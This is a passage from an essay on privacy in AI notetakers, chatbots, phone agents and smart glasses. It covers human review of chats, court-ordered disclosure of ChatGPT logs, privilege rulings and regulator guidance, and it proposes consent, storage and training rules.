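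People also review chatbot conversations. OpenAI says its staff and contractors may read a ChatGPT conversation to investigate abuse, help a user, deal with legal matters or improve the models, and that it logs every access. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. Ben has to rely on Ana to follow that advice. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The court has not yet tested that claim.

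In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published interviews with workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya. The workers labeled and described recordings from Meta's glasses to train Meta's AI models, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. They described footage of people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording," one said, as quoted by Fortune (2026).

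According to Fortune, the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. If so, the wearers had given some form of permission, but it couldn't cover a partner who walked into the room. The evidence is mainly workers' accounts, which don't show how much of the footage was intimate. They are still strong evidence that strangers saw some intimate footage, because several workers whose job was to watch the recordings described similar scenes.

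Meta ended its contract with Sama after the reports. That may have reduced the number of people watching the footage, but the workers who spoke up also lost their work on the project. Gadget Review's *Meta Fires Contractors Who Exposed Ray-Ban Glasses Privacy Scandal* reports that British and Kenyan regulators opened investigations, and that a class action in March accused Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica of breaking consumer protection law. In Kenya, a group called the Oversight Lab asked the regulator to investigate whether the companies had sent the footage across borders and whether they had assessed the risks first (TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta's smart glasses footage investigated*). The group said some data labellers were willing to give evidence anonymously.

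Reviewers can also abuse their access. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's camera company, had watched thousands of videos of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle the case.

### Advertising

In October 2025 Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. People who used the assistant could not opt out. Meta said it would not use discussions of health, religion, politics and certain other sensitive subjects to target advertising. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

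If Ana asks the assistant what to cook for her colleague Carla, who is having chemotherapy, Meta's promise should rule out advertisements based on the illness, though perhaps not advertisements for recipe boxes. Any advertisements would be aimed at Ana. Carla would have more to fear if a company linked the conversation to her own account, but Meta's announcement was about the person using the assistant.

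OpenAI says that it doesn't sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. This doesn't rule out using conversations for advertising, because a company can choose an advertisement based on a chat without showing the advertiser what the user wrote. In a lawsuit filed on May 13, 2026, the plaintiff disputes even this limited promise, alleging that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google in real time (PPC Land, 2026). The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, two of the largest advertising companies received what users typed about themselves and other people.

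### Chats that reached the wrong people

In July 2025 Fast Company reported that Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some of them about mental health and relationships. The users had created links to share their chats and ticked a box that let search engines find them. Many probably only wanted to send a link to a friend. OpenAI soon removed the option and worked with search engines to take down the results.

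In August 2025 Forbes found that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's share button had published the chats on pages that search engines could read, without warning users. A better design would have prevented users from making this mistake. Sharing a chat also exposed anyone the user had written about, and those people had even less chance to notice.

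AI notetakers have also exposed private conversations, though on a smaller scale. In 2024 an investor, Alex Bilzerian, said that Otter had emailed him a transcript after a Zoom meeting with a venture capital firm. It included hours of conversation among the firm's partners after he had left, in which they discussed failures and misleading figures at their own business. Bilzerian called off the deal, so the disclosure hurt the firm but gave him information he needed.

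### Court orders to keep and hand over chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The Times and other news publishers wanted users' chats partly to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise delete. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered personal accounts, the Team plan for small businesses and most products built on OpenAI's models, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts. If a user covered by the order deleted a chat that June, it disappeared from their screen but stayed on OpenAI's servers. The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26. In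 October, OpenAI said that it still held some data from April to September, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, then asked for 120 million, and eventually agreed to 20 million. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their articles. That would be 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI proposed to search for those chats and hand them over, and to classify the rest with software so that nobody would have to read them.

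Wang had a good answer, which was that the other chats were evidence too because OpenAI's defence relied partly on showing that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the news. On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Under that lenient standard, a judge can uphold an order without agreeing that it was the best choice.

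OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court protected thousands of wiretapped phone calls, many of them irrelevant to the case. Stein thought chats were different because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, as Jones Walker explains. He also pointed to the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the chats.

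His distinction holds for Ana, who typed her own messages, but not for the people she wrote about or the colleagues whose words she pasted in. It is even harder to apply to a notetaker, because Ben was speaking to Ana and may not have known that a provider was receiving the call. He is more like the people on the wiretapped calls than like a ChatGPT user. A judge who applied Stein's reasoning to meeting transcripts would have to decide whether one person can voluntarily submit what another person said.

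The litigants argue for access on the grounds that a company shouldn't control the only evidence against it. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), the publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began, and that it let more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample disappear while Wang's preservation order was in force. They also say that OpenAI told the court it couldn't readily search its chats, although it had already searched for the publishers' articles and held 78 million de-identified conversations. These allegations explain why the publishers didn't want to rely on OpenAI to run the search. A neutral expert could have searched the sample for both sides, which would have exposed far fewer people without requiring the publishers to trust OpenAI.

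In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). By November 2 the publishers were waiting for the court to rule on whether it could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

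Other providers may resist less. In a separate copyright case brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Ben depends on the provider to object for him, and the provider may have its own reasons to settle quietly.

### Whether chats with an AI can be privileged

Attorney-client privilege lets people keep confidential discussions with their lawyers out of evidence. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, claimed this privilege for 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. He had used the chatbot to work out his defence after learning that prosecutors were investigating him, and later shared the results with his lawyers. The FBI found the documents when it searched his home.

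In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. Attorney-client privilege didn't protect the chats because Claude isn't a lawyer, which the judge thought was enough to decide the point. The chats also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to others, including government regulators. Heppner's lawyers also hadn't told him to consult Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. Because they hadn't, Heppner's claim under the work product doctrine also failed, since that doctrine protects material prepared by lawyers, or at their request, for a court case.

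Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and worry about people who need AI to get legal help, such as a defendant who uses an AI translator to talk to a lawyer. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend the ruling. The two papers disagree mainly about whether an AI system is something a person talks to or writes with. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month as *Heppner*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan treated ChatGPT as a tool and protected the work of a woman who was representing herself. Her case differs from *Heppner* because she had no lawyer whose request to use AI could have affected the outcome.

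Rakoff's point about confidentiality could affect meetings more than his first reason does. Suppose Ana's notetaker joins a call between Ben and the company's lawyer. A lawyer is present, so the question is whether the notetaker's provider makes the call no longer confidential. If the provider is allowed to train on the call or share it, a judge who follows Rakoff has grounds to rule that confidentiality is lost. A paid business account may not remove the risk. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business services on which employees ask legal questions.

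### Meeting transcripts as evidence

Some corporate lawyers now remove AI notetakers before a meeting begins, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). They worry that an opponent can demand the transcript, including jokes and statements the speaker quickly corrected. PYMNTS cites the law firm Fisher Phillips, which says that employees' lawyers now routinely ask for meeting recordings, transcripts and summaries.

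Records that worry a company can help an employee. If Carla's employer dismissed her and then denied knowing about her cancer, the transcript of Ana's call could prove that her colleagues had discussed it. Carla never agreed to that record, yet it might be her best evidence. Lawyers who advise companies to remove notetakers protect their clients from accurate remarks as well as misleading ones.

Transcripts can be unreliable, however. According to Bloomberg Government, a federal court in South Carolina refused to consider automatically generated transcripts in *Dixon v. Royal Live Oaks Academy of the Arts* (2024) because they contained errors. If the software heard "I can take Carla's clients" when Ben said "I can't take Carla's clients", the transcript would be worse than Ana's memory. Checking a transcript requires the audio, so deleting recordings for privacy makes errors harder to correct.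 Courts will also have to decide whether the customer or the provider controls a transcript and must produce it.

### Whether removing names protects people

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some chats for longer after de-identifying them. In court, though, OpenAI argued that removing names, contact details and account numbers doesn't make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. That is true, and it also applies to OpenAI's own exception to deletion, under which the company no longer promises to delete a chat at a user's request once it has separated the chat from the user's account. OpenAI can fairly reply that keeping a chat inside its own systems is safer than giving it to an opponent in court, but the chat contains the same text in both cases.

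OpenAI reminded the court that in 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 people with numbers in place of their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches, which included local businesses and people who shared her surname. They could link these searches because each person kept the same number throughout. A single chat usually contains fewer clues, but software can now use them with little human effort. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could infer details such as where someone lived from their Reddit comments, with up to 85% accuracy. Such details narrow down who a person might be, but don't identify them on their own.

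Ben's sentence shows how much depends on who is reading.

| Version | A stranger learns | A coworker learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Carla has cancer, so I'm taking the Hartmann account until spring" | Carla's first name and her illness | That Carla has cancer |
| "[Name] has cancer, so I'm taking the [company] account until spring" | That someone has cancer | Probably that Carla has cancer |
| "[Name] is away, so I'm taking the [company] account" | Almost nothing | That Carla is away |

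Removing names hides a person's identity quite well from strangers, but it does little against people who know that only one colleague is away until spring, the people Carla most wants to keep the diagnosis from. The third version protects her by leaving out the illness, but software would have to recognise every such detail to do the same. Audio is harder still to anonymise, because people who know Ben will recognise his voice even if nobody says his name.

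Removing everything that might be private from chats can leave too little to be useful. When OpenAI first produced the 20 million chats, its software had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put that at over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable", according to the publishers' motion. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust" and produced a less redacted version in January 2026.

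## What permission, ownership and control would require in practice

Software can't reliably remove mentions of Carla's illness from a transcript, so the most useful rules apply before and during the call. They also have to be specific enough to check. An auditor can test whether a notetaker stops when Ben presses a button and whether the provider deleted the audio on the promised date, but not whether the notetaker "respects privacy".

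One tick box often covers four separate permissions: to capture what people say, to store it, to share it and to train models on it. Someone may well agree to have their words captured but not used for training. Regulators have started to treat these permissions separately, but they disagree about when consent is required.

### What regulators have asked for

The most detailed official rules concern town councils. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Datenschutz-Leitfaden für KI-Transkription von Gemeinderatssitzungen in Baden-Württemberg* (2026), a guide from a German state's data protection authority, requires the council to adopt a local rule that permits the recording and lists the safeguards, rather than rely on consent. The software may then transcribe invited experts, as well as councillors and officials, who speak in an official role, but not residents who ask questions, so the chair has to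 pause it for them.

A second compulsory pause would have helped Carla. When the council turns to a staff matter, such as someone's health, the chair must stop the recording. Afterwards the chair can dictate the outcome for the software to transcribe, if that creates no new risks. On Ana's call, the outcome would be "Carla is away until spring and Ben has three of her clients". This protects the person discussed without anyone having to contact her. But the chair has to anticipate the subject, which is easier with a printed agenda than on a call where Ben mentions cancer in passing.

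The guide also bans matching voices against reference samples and training AI models on the recordings. Someone must check every summary and at least a sample of the transcript. The council must set a maximum storage period or delete the audio and transcript promptly once the minutes are final.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, addresses organisations in general and leaves more room for consent. *AI voice transcription*, from January 2026, treats transcribing a meeting and training on it as separate purposes, each with its own legal basis. Organisations must tell speakers beforehand whether people will listen to them, for instance to correct the software. *AI Voice Transcription (II)*, from April, rejects the common convention that people consent by joining a call after a warning. Any consent ends with the session, and a visible or audible signal must show throughout that the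 recording is on.

Tacit consent is enough under section 201 of the German Criminal Code, according to the law firm Brandi, so someone who knows about the recording and doesn't object has agreed. An employer that relies on consent must still meet the GDPR's stricter requirements.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents in January 2026 but called it "early-stage thinking" and told organisations not to treat it as guidance, according to NAVEX's *Key data protection considerations for agentic AI in the UK*. In May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI. Until then, the ICO's own practice offers an example. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot phase* explains that it may transcribe Teams conversations on the basis of its public duties or legitimate interests instead of consent, and that Microsoft doesn't train on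 the data. When Germany's regulators met in Berlin in 2026, the chair announced an audio recording for the minutes, according to their joint conference, DSK (2026).

The nearest European guidance predates today's notetakers. The EDPB's *Lignes directrices 02/2021 sur les assistants vocaux virtuels* (2021), on voice assistants, distinguishes carrying out a spoken request from improving the software. Under the ePrivacy rules, only improving the software requires separate consent. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* reports that France's CNIL put transcription tools for call centres and video meetings on its 2026 work programme.

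In July, the French advisory council CIANum went further on agents. Its *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) urges the EDPB to write recommendations for them. It proposes letting users choose which data an agent can open and keeping a log of the data and outside services it used for each task. Each agent would have its own memory, with contents that expire, and a person would approve the riskiest actions. These controls are sensible, but nearly all of them are for Ana to use. Carla wouldn't learn that the agent had found her sick note, because only Ana could read the log.

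In a March 2025 checklist, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner advised employers to decide which generative AI tools staff may use, what information they may enter and how to store the results. So whether Ana may paste a transcript into a chatbot depends largely on her employer.

Ontario's privacy commissioner issued guidance on AI scribes for the health sector in January 2026, after an incident at a hospital. A doctor who no longer worked there was still on the invitation list for a regular meeting about patients. In September 2024, the doctor's Otter notetaker joined without the doctor and emailed notes to everyone on the list, including other former staff. The patients weren't present, so consent from everyone in the meeting wouldn't have protected them, but a waiting room where the host admits each attendee might have.

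### A standard for four systems

The proposal in the following table combines the stricter parts of this guidance with the distinctions between the five views. It goes beyond current law in some places and falls short of it in others.

| | Meeting notetaker | AI phone agent | Personal agent in an inbox | Smart glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell, and when | Everyone, in the invitation and by a signal throughout | The caller, in the first sentence | Recipients, in each message the agent writes | People nearby, before recording starts |
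| Capture | Colleagues can object; outsiders must say yes | Staying on the line permits only what the call needs | The user's permission is enough | People in the conversation must say yes; the software blurs or discards the rest |
| Store | Audio until people have checked the transcript; transcript until a set date | The order or booking; a recording only if the caller agrees | No separate memory of other people once the task ends | Nothing that identifies passers-by |
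| Share | People who attended, and others who need it | The business the caller rang | Only what the recipient needs; the user approves sensitive details | Only with the agreement of everyone recognisable |
| Train | A separate yes from each speaker | A separate yes from the caller | Never on other people's messages without their own yes | A separate yes from everyone recognisable |
| Refuse without an account | Press pause, or ask | Press a key for a person or a callback | Ask the user to exclude a conversation | Tell the wearer, who must stop |
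| See, correct or delete without an account | A link sent to each person's address | A reference number given on the call | A request to the user or provider | A request to the wearer on the spot |

In ordinary meetings among colleagues, the notetaker can run unless somebody objects. Requiring everyone to click yes is less protective than it looks if the prompt shows who said no, because many employees will click yes to avoid attention. In a group, an anonymous pause button takes less courage to use. Supporters of all-party consent would reject this arrangement because silence isn't agreement, and supporters of one-party consent would dislike it because the button gives Ben the veto they want to deny him. I think this arrangement is the better compromise for routine meetings, although under Spanish guidance an employer couldn't describe Ben's silence as consent and would need to rely on legitimate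 interests.

Recording clients and other outsiders requires their consent because they haven't seen the employer's policy and may not expect a recording. GDD (2026), a German data protection association, makes the same distinction in its model policy for video calls, which relies on legitimate interests for internal participants and consent for external ones. The law firm SKW Schwarz advises that legitimate interests generally can't justify transcribing job interviews, disciplinary hearings or individual HR meetings. In those meetings, the notetaker should stay off unless the applicant or employee wants it. Live captions that leave no record shouldn't require anyone's consent.

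A caller can object to an AI phone agent listening only by ending the conversation, so the standard limits what the caller permits by staying on the line and provides an alternative to hanging up. A one-party rule would let the business decide all this alone. A strict all-party rule would require the caller to consent by pressing a key before the agent heard anything.

Nobody can ask the hundreds of people who have written to Ana over the years for consent, so an all-party rule would in effect stop her agent from opening old mail. The standard here therefore requires only one party's consent and limits what the agent may keep and send. If Ben had to license his emails to Ana's software before it could read them, as some supporters of ownership would argue, spam filters would be ruled out too. Telling Ben that an agent wrote the message he received at least lets him decide what to put in his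 reply.

Glasses need the strictest rule on capture because bystanders have the least warning. PPC Land reports that the light on the second generation of Meta's glasses doesn't come on when the wearer only asks the assistant about the surroundings. The Hamburg investigators also found stickers and paints that hid the light without triggering the sensor meant to detect a cover. They cited a 2025 EU court ruling on body cameras that requires people to be given the essential facts at the moment of recording. A wearer can do that aloud at a dinner table but not on a busy street, so software has to deal with passers-by.

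The German human rights organisation HateAid goes further in *Big Brother auf der Nase* (2026), which announces a criminal complaint against Meta, its eyewear partners and several retailers, and calls for a ban on selling one model of smart glasses. A ban would settle the bystanders' complaint, but it would also take the glasses away from blind wearers. *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026), a survey by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, found that 43% would wear smart glasses and 76% didn't want others to record them with a pair. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 19% would wear the glasses but don't want to be recorded by someone else wearing them.

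### After the recording

Ben needs time to correct the transcript before the audio is deleted. The AEPD gives the example of software that transcribes the surname "Schindler" as "Hitler". It requires the organisation to correct such errors without undue delay and to plan for them in advance. Two weeks would let most people check their own words. A defender of one-party consent can fairly say that nobody makes Ana destroy her notebooks, so the deletion deadline should apply to the full transcript and the provider's copies, and she should be free to keep a short note of the meeting's decisions. People who want providers to be unable to read conversations might accept a longer period if only Ana's devices held the decryption key, though she would still have her searchable archive.

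Sharing needs its own permission because much of the harm comes from the automatic email. A notetaker should send nothing until Ana has chosen the recipients. This follows from contextual integrity and from Petronio's idea that people who share a secret also share a duty to follow its rules. The one-party view weighs against this requirement, since Ana may normally tell anyone what she heard, but she can keep that freedom by sending the email herself.

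Consent to training has to be a separate choice, and refusing must not affect the service. Supporters of all-party consent and supporters of ownership would agree, though some supporters of ownership would also want Ben to be paid. Supporters of use limits would add that Ben can't consent for Carla, so the provider must remove what he said about her before training. Supporters of unreadable systems would forbid training altogether. The requirement conflicts only with a strong version of one-party consent, in which Ana's permission covers whatever the provider wants to do.

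PPC Land reports that, in the Hamburg commissioner's view, wearers who leave training on for their glasses data become jointly responsible with Meta for strangers' data. The wearer and Meta each need a legal basis for using that data, and the commissioner thought they would rarely have one. Wearers are unlikely to work this out themselves, which is a good reason to have training off by default.

Ben also needs access to the record. The AEPD holds that an organisation can't refuse him access merely because other people speak in the recording, when it can mask their data. If the provider sends a link to the address on his calendar invitation, he can view the record without opening an account or supplying a voice sample. The linked page should let him read the transcript, mark errors and ask for deletion. Everyone on the call should see when someone has removed a passage. Otherwise, Ben could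 erase his promise to take three clients without the others knowing.

This doesn't work for a stranger in the background of a video. To find her, Meta would have to compare her face with its stored footage, which would create a worse privacy problem than the one she wanted solved. The GDPR doesn't require companies to identify people just so that they can exercise their rights. She therefore has to be protected by early blurring and deletion.

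A single delete button should also remove every copy of a conversation. The Hamburg investigators found that deleting a chat with Meta's assistant left the wearer's question in a separate voice log, and that withdrawing permission to store recordings didn't remove the old ones. If wearers can easily miss a copy of their own words, a bystander who asks them to delete something can't be sure that every copy is gone.

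### Tools for refusing

Some of these controls already exist. Microsoft Teams can require each participant to agree before speaking, switching on a camera or sharing a screen in a recorded meeting. BaySF's *Einwilligungserklärung zur Teilnahme an Videokonferenzen mit Aufzeichnung und Transkription* (2026), the Bavarian state forestry company's consent form for such calls, mentions speaker labels and possible summaries by Copilot. Unlike a banner, the Teams prompt lets participants refuse, but anyone who does can only watch. Ben could keep his voice out of the recording only by not speaking. A better prompt would switch the notetaker off or leave out his words if he refused.

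Pause buttons vary more. MoFo notes that some notetakers let only the host or subscriber change the settings, while others let every participant pause or stop the transcription. The firm advises providers to test these controls regularly. A useful test would check whether the audio stops reaching the provider's servers, because Ben couldn't tell a button that stops the audio from one that only hides the captions.

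For written conversations, WhatsApp introduced a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy in April 2025. It stops people from exporting a chat, saving its media automatically or using its messages in WhatsApp's AI features. The setting gives Ben some control over software on Ana's phone, which few other tools do. Ana can still take a screenshot, and an agent that reads her screen could get around the setting in the same way.

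Under IEEE 7012, a technical standard for machine-readable privacy terms, a person's software offers a website a standard set of terms, rather than the website offering terms to the person. One such term is that the website may use data only for the requested service. The website accepts or declines, and both sides keep a record. This works better for Ana than for Ben, because her software deals with the notetaker's provider and his doesn't. A meeting platform could extend it to Ben by attaching each participant's terms to the call and admitting only notetakers whose providers accept them. Ben would then set "no training" once instead of raising it in every meeting.

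Such signals need legal force. Websites widely ignored Do Not Track, a browser signal for opting out of tracking across websites. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has had more effect in California because state law requires businesses to treat it as a request not to sell or share personal data. Supporters of ownership and of all-party consent should both welcome a similar signal for meetings. Critics of consent would point out that Carla still couldn't send one, since she isn't on the call.

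For glasses, the research designs SITARA and See Me If You Can blur faces until the person agrees to appear. This is a much better default than a light, because a passer-by who notices nothing stays blurred. However, a voice or coat can still identify someone whose face is blurred, and somebody has to match each person's agreement to the right face. Also, if the glasses send the original video to a server before blurring it, the company still receives the unblurred faces.

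There is little evidence that any of these tools works in daily life, and some kinds were still only proposals when Chen and colleagues reviewed them. The Hamburg test of the recording light is a good model for further tests because the investigators tried the device in different conditions and looked for ways to defeat it. A similar test of a notetaker would have someone without an account try to stop it, get a copy and delete a sentence, and would time each step.

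### Who pays

Most of the requirements are cheap to build, but several take time from people who gain nothing from them.

| Requirement | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and a continuous signal | Design work, then a few seconds per meeting | Provider, then everyone present |
| A pause button for anyone | Gaps in the notes | User, and colleagues who missed the meeting |
| A person or callback for callers | Wages and slower service | Business, and customers through prices |
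| Checking and deleting transcripts | Staff time | Employer |
| Approving an agent's sensitive messages | Interruptions | User |
| Separate permission to train | Less training data | Provider, and speakers its software understands badly |
| Requests from people without accounts | Identity checks and searches | Provider and employer |
| Blurring in the glasses | Battery life and processing power | Manufacturer and wearer |

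Checking summaries could easily become an employer's largest cost. If a company records 200 meetings a week and a careful check of each summary takes five minutes, the checks take almost 17 hours a week. The company may still benefit if the software saves more time than that, but it can't skip the checks and has to subtract the time they take from the saving. The expense also gives the company a reason to record fewer meetings, which people who favour limits on use would welcome.

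Checking an AI tool is a greater burden per recorded call for small organisations than for large ones. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* tells health and care organisations to assess independently whether their chosen AI scribe complies with data protection and confidentiality law. A large hospital has staff for this, but a small clinic may have to rely on the provider's assurances. *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reports that the ICO plans a resource to help public bodies and small businesses check ready-made AI tools. Regulators could further reduce duplicated work by letting organisations share one technical assessment of a product and assess only their own use of it.

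The phone requirement is hardest on a plumber who bought an AI agent because nobody could answer the phone during a job, but offering a callback costs the plumber much less than employing a receptionist. A hospital or a bank has a weaker excuse for making callers talk to software.

Providers would lose the most from the rule on training. They can recover part of the loss by paying volunteers, but those volunteers may not include enough people with strong accents or speech impairments, whom current software already understands less well. Providers should invite and pay these people to contribute. Recording everyone by default would also collect their voices, but it would mean recording people who never wanted to help.

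### Ana's call under two rules

Suppose first that the rule is stricter than the standard in the table. It requires every participant's consent, a pause for personal matters and separate permission for training. Before the call, two questions appear on Ben's screen. He agrees to the notes but not to training.

The software has already recorded Ben mentioning that Carla has started cancer treatment, so Ana presses a button that removes the last minute. She then dictates that Carla is away until spring and that Ben will take three of her clients. Ana and Ben both receive the summary. Ben corrects a client's name through his link, and two weeks later the provider deletes the audio. The process takes Ana and Ben a few minutes and gives the provider no information it can use.

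The rule depends on Ana noticing the problem. If she forgets to press the button, Ben can still delete the sentence, but Carla can't ask for its removal because she doesn't know about it. Ana also remembers the diagnosis and may repeat it to a client. If Ben had refused the notetaker, Ana would have taken notes by hand, and they might later have disagreed about how many clients he accepted.

Under a light rule, Ana only has to announce the notetaker, and the provider's terms cover everything else. She says it is on, and Ben doesn't object because he wants to get the meeting over with. The software transcribes his remark about Carla and emails a summary to everyone invited, so Carla reads about her illness just above a list of her clients. The provider removes the names from its copy and trains on the rest. Ana spent five seconds on the announcement and has an exact record of Ben's promise.

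Carla would probably prefer the strict rule, unless she later had to prove that her employer knew about her illness. Under that rule, Ana would have deleted the best evidence in order to protect Carla, so Carla would have to persuade Ana or Ben to testify against their employer.
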